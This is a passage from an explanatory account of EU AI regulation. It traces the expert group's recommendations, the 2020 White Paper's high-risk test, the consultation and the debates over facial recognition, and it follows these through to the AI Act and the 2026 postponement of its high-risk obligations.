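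The expert group went further in June with its 33 policy recommendations, which O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, lists in *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*. Five concern governance and regulation. Their titles are cautious, with one asking the EU to "consider the need for new regulation", but their contents were more specific. According to Smuha's summary, the experts wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and checks before use for systems that significantly affect people's lives. They also opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. Several of Metzinger's red lines had therefore returned within three months as advice to governments.

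Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting these recommendations, although Bonefeld-Dahl's association saw little need for stricter laws. That may explain the cautious titles. It also means the call to consider binding rules did not come from campaigners alone.

The trial of the assessment list ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Participants could fill in a survey or post comments on the Alliance's forum, and some organisations gave longer interviews. The decision to legislate can't have rested on the results, because von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July, soon after the trial began, and her Commission took office on the day it ended.

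The Commission designed the trial to find out whether the list was workable and how to improve it, not to settle whether voluntary guidance was enough. To judge self-regulation, it would also have needed to know whether companies with bad answers changed their products and what companies outside the trial were doing.

This sequence supports neither side fully. Smuha had hoped that practical testing would inform the law, but the political decision came first. Metzinger had warned that ethical debate would hold off regulation, yet the promise of a law came about three months after the Guidelines. He could still argue that the Commission might have started on a law in 2018, and later events do not rule that out.

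The experts published the revised assessment list in July 2020, five months after the White Paper. It is available as a web-based questionnaire, and companies still assess themselves. Vestager welcomed it as a practical guide, according to EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy #ArtificialIntelligence*. In April 2020, two philosophers in the group, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, had asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether its ethicists had been merely a fig leaf. The White Paper proposed binding rules, but they thought the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

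### What the AI Act took from the seven requirements

The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its AI legislation. Most have a clear counterpart in the AI Act's obligations, which fall mainly on high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor, overrule and stop a high-risk system |
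| Technical robustness and safety | Makers must manage risks and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Makers must meet quality standards for data; privacy remains mostly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | High-risk systems need logs and instructions; chatbots must be recognisable as AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Makers must look for bias in their data and take steps against it |
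| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Makers must document the system and assess it before sale; authorities can impose fines |

The experts had intended the seven requirements to apply to all AI systems, and in 2023 the European Parliament tried to write general principles based on them into the law for every system. The final Act includes the requirements only in its preamble, as non-binding principles. It bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but not autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military AI.

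Recruitment software counts as high-risk under the Act, so the company in the earlier example would have to examine its data for bias, keep technical records and let recruiters overrule the ranking. The Act does not define fair selection either, and the company would still carry out the assessment itself, much as under the Guidelines. But it would also have to sign a declaration that the system complies with the law, and if the declaration was false, the authorities could take the software off the market and fine the company.

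## Which uses of AI should face binding rules

The White Paper grew out of Ursula von der Leyen's promise of AI legislation in her first 100 days as Commission president. The Commission adopted it on her 81st day in office, within the deadline, but it was not legislation. The bill followed fourteen months later.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has one half on "excellence", which extended the investment policy of the Coordinated Plan, and one on "trust", which dealt with rules. In the first half, the Commission kept the plan's investment target and proposed new research and testing centres, at least one advice centre specialising in AI in each member state, and a programme to help hospitals and other public services buy AI.

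The Commission argued that existing law fell short, a point Sioli later left out of her Dutch interview. It said that opaque systems made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce. General product safety law covered goods but not services, and it focused on risks at the time of sale, although software can change with every update. More than 350 organisations had tested the expert group's assessment list, and the Commission concluded from their feedback that in many sectors no law specifically required transparency, traceability or human oversight.

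The Commission also worried that national governments would act separately. Malta had introduced voluntary certification for AI, Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. In early 2020, none of these yet forced a company to build different products for different countries.

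### The high-risk test

The Commission did not want to impose the same obligations on every AI system, for the reasons of proportionality that Sioli gave in public. It proposed to bind only high-risk uses and to identify them with two questions:

1. Does the system operate in a sector where significant risks are likely? The law would contain a complete list of such sectors. The Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts.
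2. Is this particular use likely to cause significant risks? Possible signs were a risk of injury or death, a serious effect on someone's legal rights, or an effect that people can't reasonably avoid.

A use would normally count as high-risk only if the answer to both questions was yes.

The Commission gave the example of software that schedules hospital appointments. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in this software may only double-book patients, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous. The software is therefore exempt from the new rules, though existing law still applies. If the hospital then used the same software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, a mistake could delay urgent treatment. That use would be high-risk, even if the hospital had changed very little of the code.

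Recruitment causes the opposite problem. If a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants, a biased ranking can deprive people of a livelihood, so the use is risky. But selling groceries isn't risky, and retail was not among the sectors the Commission named, so the software would not have counted as high-risk on the two questions alone. The Commission therefore proposed that AI used in recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, should always count as high-risk. It made the same exception for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies", and was willing to consider others for uses that affect consumers.

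Even these exceptions did not cover everything that concerned the Commission. It did not list finance among the risky sectors or lending among the exceptions, yet one of its examples of how people should supervise high-risk systems was software that turns down credit card applications. The list of sectors was only illustrative, so the Commission may have meant to add finance later. But the inconsistency points to a difficulty with judging risk by sector, because the harm a decision does to someone depends little on the industry of the company that makes it. The main benefit of asking about sectors was certainty, since a company making video games, for example, would have known at once that the rules probably did not apply to it.

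### Requirements, checks and a label

For high-risk systems, the Commission proposed six kinds of requirements, drawing on the expert group's seven:

- training data: broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid illegal discrimination
- records: documentation of the data and training methods and, in some cases, the data themselves
- information: clear statements of the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy, and notice to people that they are dealing with AI
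- robustness and accuracy: reproducible results, and the ability to cope with errors and attacks
- human oversight: a degree of human control suited to the use
- remote biometric identification: specific requirements, which the Commission did not spell out

The Commission suggested several forms of human oversight. Only a person would be allowed to reject an application for social security benefits, while software could reject a credit card application as long as someone could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car could have a stop button, and its designers could also make it stop when poor visibility made its sensors unreliable.

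Before sale, a high-risk system would have to pass a "prior conformity assessment", which could include testing, inspection or certification. The EU already had such procedures for many products, and the Commission wanted to use them where possible. For the supermarket's software, an assessor might check whether the training data represented women and ethnic minorities well enough. If not, the developer would have to fix this, for instance by retraining the system. A system that kept learning after sale might need several assessments. National authorities would also check systems already in use, since software that ranks applicants fairly for one job may not do so for another.

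Companies outside the high-risk category could apply for a voluntary quality label, but any company that used it would have to meet its requirements. The label partly solved a problem with the trust argument, which is that people may distrust systems the law doesn't cover. But a label can reassure shoppers only if enough companies adopt it for people to recognise it.

### The consultation and the critics

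The public consultation ran until 14 June 2020, almost four weeks longer than planned. It drew 1,215 contributions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the AI Act proposal. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, and academic and research institutions 152. The Commission gives a total of more than 1,250 elsewhere in the memorandum, probably because it added the roughly 50 position papers that arrived without a questionnaire.

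Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a note for the law journal eucrim on the Commission's own summary, reports that 90% of participants feared AI could breach fundamental rights. On the main question, 42.5% wanted to limit the new rules to high-risk uses, 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit, and the remaining 27% or so took neither position. The Commission later wrote that most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. Both findings can be true, because someone may want the rules to vary with risk and still want some rules for lower-risk uses. But the White Paper's version of that approach, with binding requirements only for high-risk uses, did not have a majority.

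The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, said in a June 2020 opinion that the definition of high-risk was too narrow. It wanted a more graduated scale and more attention to harm to groups and to society. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wanted developers and users of any AI system to show first that it would not violate human rights. These critics objected to a single threshold, which would impose all the new obligations on systems just above it and none on those just below. More levels would reduce that difference, but companies could then dispute more boundaries.

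Others thought the Commission might go too far. The Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank that favours free markets, supported a risk-based approach with reservations. In October 2020, fourteen member states, including Denmark, France and Poland, asked in a joint paper that classifying AI as high-risk be the exception, and recommended voluntary labels, self-regulation and technical standards. Its title described innovative and trustworthy AI as "two sides of the same coin", the phrase Sioli used at CSIS five years later.

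The European Parliament wanted to go further than those governments. It can't formally propose laws, but on 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. The draft's lists of high-risk sectors and uses included finance, which the Commission had not named, and defence, although the Commission had excluded military AI from the White Paper. Von der Leyen had committed to responding to such requests with legislation, so the resolution carried more weight than an ordinary appeal.

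### Facial recognition in public places

People disagreed about whether the EU should allow facial recognition in public places at all, though few disputed that it was risky. The high-risk test could not settle the question, because the law permits high-risk uses subject to conditions.

The Commission used "remote biometric identification" to mean continuously identifying many people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. An airport passport gate, by contrast, compares one traveller with one photograph. Errors matter much more when a system makes many comparisons. If cameras at a station check 100,000 people a day against a watch list and wrongly match one in a thousand, the police get 100 false alarms a day, and perhaps a handful of real suspects.

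A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 included a possible ban on facial recognition in public places for three to five years. It would have applied to public authorities and companies while experts worked out how to assess and manage the risks. The drafters had not recommended the ban, so leaving it out of the final text was less of a retreat by the Commission than it seemed. They had warned that a ban might hold back the technology, and preferred to rely on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

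In the final version, the Commission promised a broad European debate about which circumstances, "if any", might justify such identification. Shortly before publication, Vestager said the GDPR already ruled it out, because nobody can obtain consent from everyone who walks past a camera. She wanted Europe to pause and consider whether to allow any exceptions.

Vestager's argument works better for shops than for governments. The GDPR allows biometric data to be processed on grounds other than consent. The White Paper gave substantial public interest as the main one, and a national law can invoke it. A separate directive allows the police to process biometric data when strictly necessary and with safeguards in place. Existing law therefore did not impose a pause on the authorities most likely to want the technology.

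Christakis and Becuywe (2021), in *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, report that France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark said in the consultation that public security could justify using facial recognition under strict legal conditions. The campaign Reclaim Your Face and the Greens called for a total ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places. The European Data Protection Supervisor had supported a moratorium in its June opinion. Replies to the consultation were mixed on a ban, although an overwhelming majority wanted new rules of some kind.

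Those who preferred safeguards to a ban could argue that developers can correct the technology's known faults. In the White Paper, the Commission cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that programs for guessing gender from faces made few errors with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. Better training data can narrow such gaps. But the case for a ban would remain even if the technology made no errors, because people who know that the police can identify everyone at a demonstration may stay at home. Greater accuracy gives them more reason to do so. Requiring a judge's approval can limit how the police use the cameras, but protesters still have to trust the police to respect that limit.

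In April 2021, the Commission proposed prohibiting the police from identifying people in "real time" in public places, with exceptions. The police could still look for a suspect in any of 32 categories of crime if the offence carried a prison sentence of at least three years. They would need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and each member state could decide whether to allow the exceptions. Participants in the workshop that Christakis and Becuywe describe thought the Commission left this choice to governments because policing and national security are mainly national responsibilities.

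The prohibition also did not cover many uses, such as shops and stadiums scanning their visitors or the police searching recorded images after a crime. Data protection law applied to all of these uses, and the systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but campaigners had asked for much more.

### What became of the test

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission dropped the requirement that both the sector and the use be risky. Under the proposal, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as certain machines, or if its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses. Recruitment, which the White Paper had covered through an exception, was on that list. The final AI Act keeps this structure. Its list also includes credit scoring and software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary appointment scheduling.

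Before choosing this design, the Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for all AI. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version of the assessment of these options in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. The Commission settled on binding rules for high-risk systems and replaced the proposed label with voluntary codes of conduct.

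The Commission also moved closer to what business wanted on checks before sale. The White Paper had suggested giving the assessments to independent bodies. But more than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, preferred that companies assess their own systems and authorities check afterwards. The proposal let the makers of most listed systems do their own assessment. It required an outside assessor for remote biometric identification unless the maker fully followed official technical standards.

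The Commission's White Paper contained no bans, but its later proposal outlawed certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, as well as most real-time identification by the police. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices. The law has bans at the top, high-risk systems below them and lighter transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, so it resembles the German advisers' scale more than the White Paper's single threshold.

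A weaker version of the question about the particular use remains. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk obligations if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The company makes that judgement itself, but must document it and register the system.

The Commission based its approach on sector and use in 2020, and on the maker's intended purpose in 2021. Neither approach suited a model without a particular purpose. One customer may use a large language model to book appointments and another to rank job applicants. The White Paper would have classed the second use as high-risk, but the employer could hardly have checked training data that another company had collected, and the developer could have said it had not built the model for recruitment. The Commission's omission of such models is understandable, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, nineteen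 months after the 2021 proposal.

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The chapter regulates these models according to their capabilities. This departs from the high-risk test but fits another idea in the White Paper, that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk.

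The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but most of its high-risk obligations have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Council and Parliament adopted in July 2026, postponed them. For listed uses such as recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, it moved back a year to 2 August 2028.

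The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself how to meet requirements such as using sufficiently representative data. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

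The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users, saves time or improves performance no longer counts, even inside a regulated product. Legislators also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Job applicants rejected by recruitment software this month still have to rely mainly on the discrimination and data protection laws that the Commission found in 2020 to be hard to enforce against AI.
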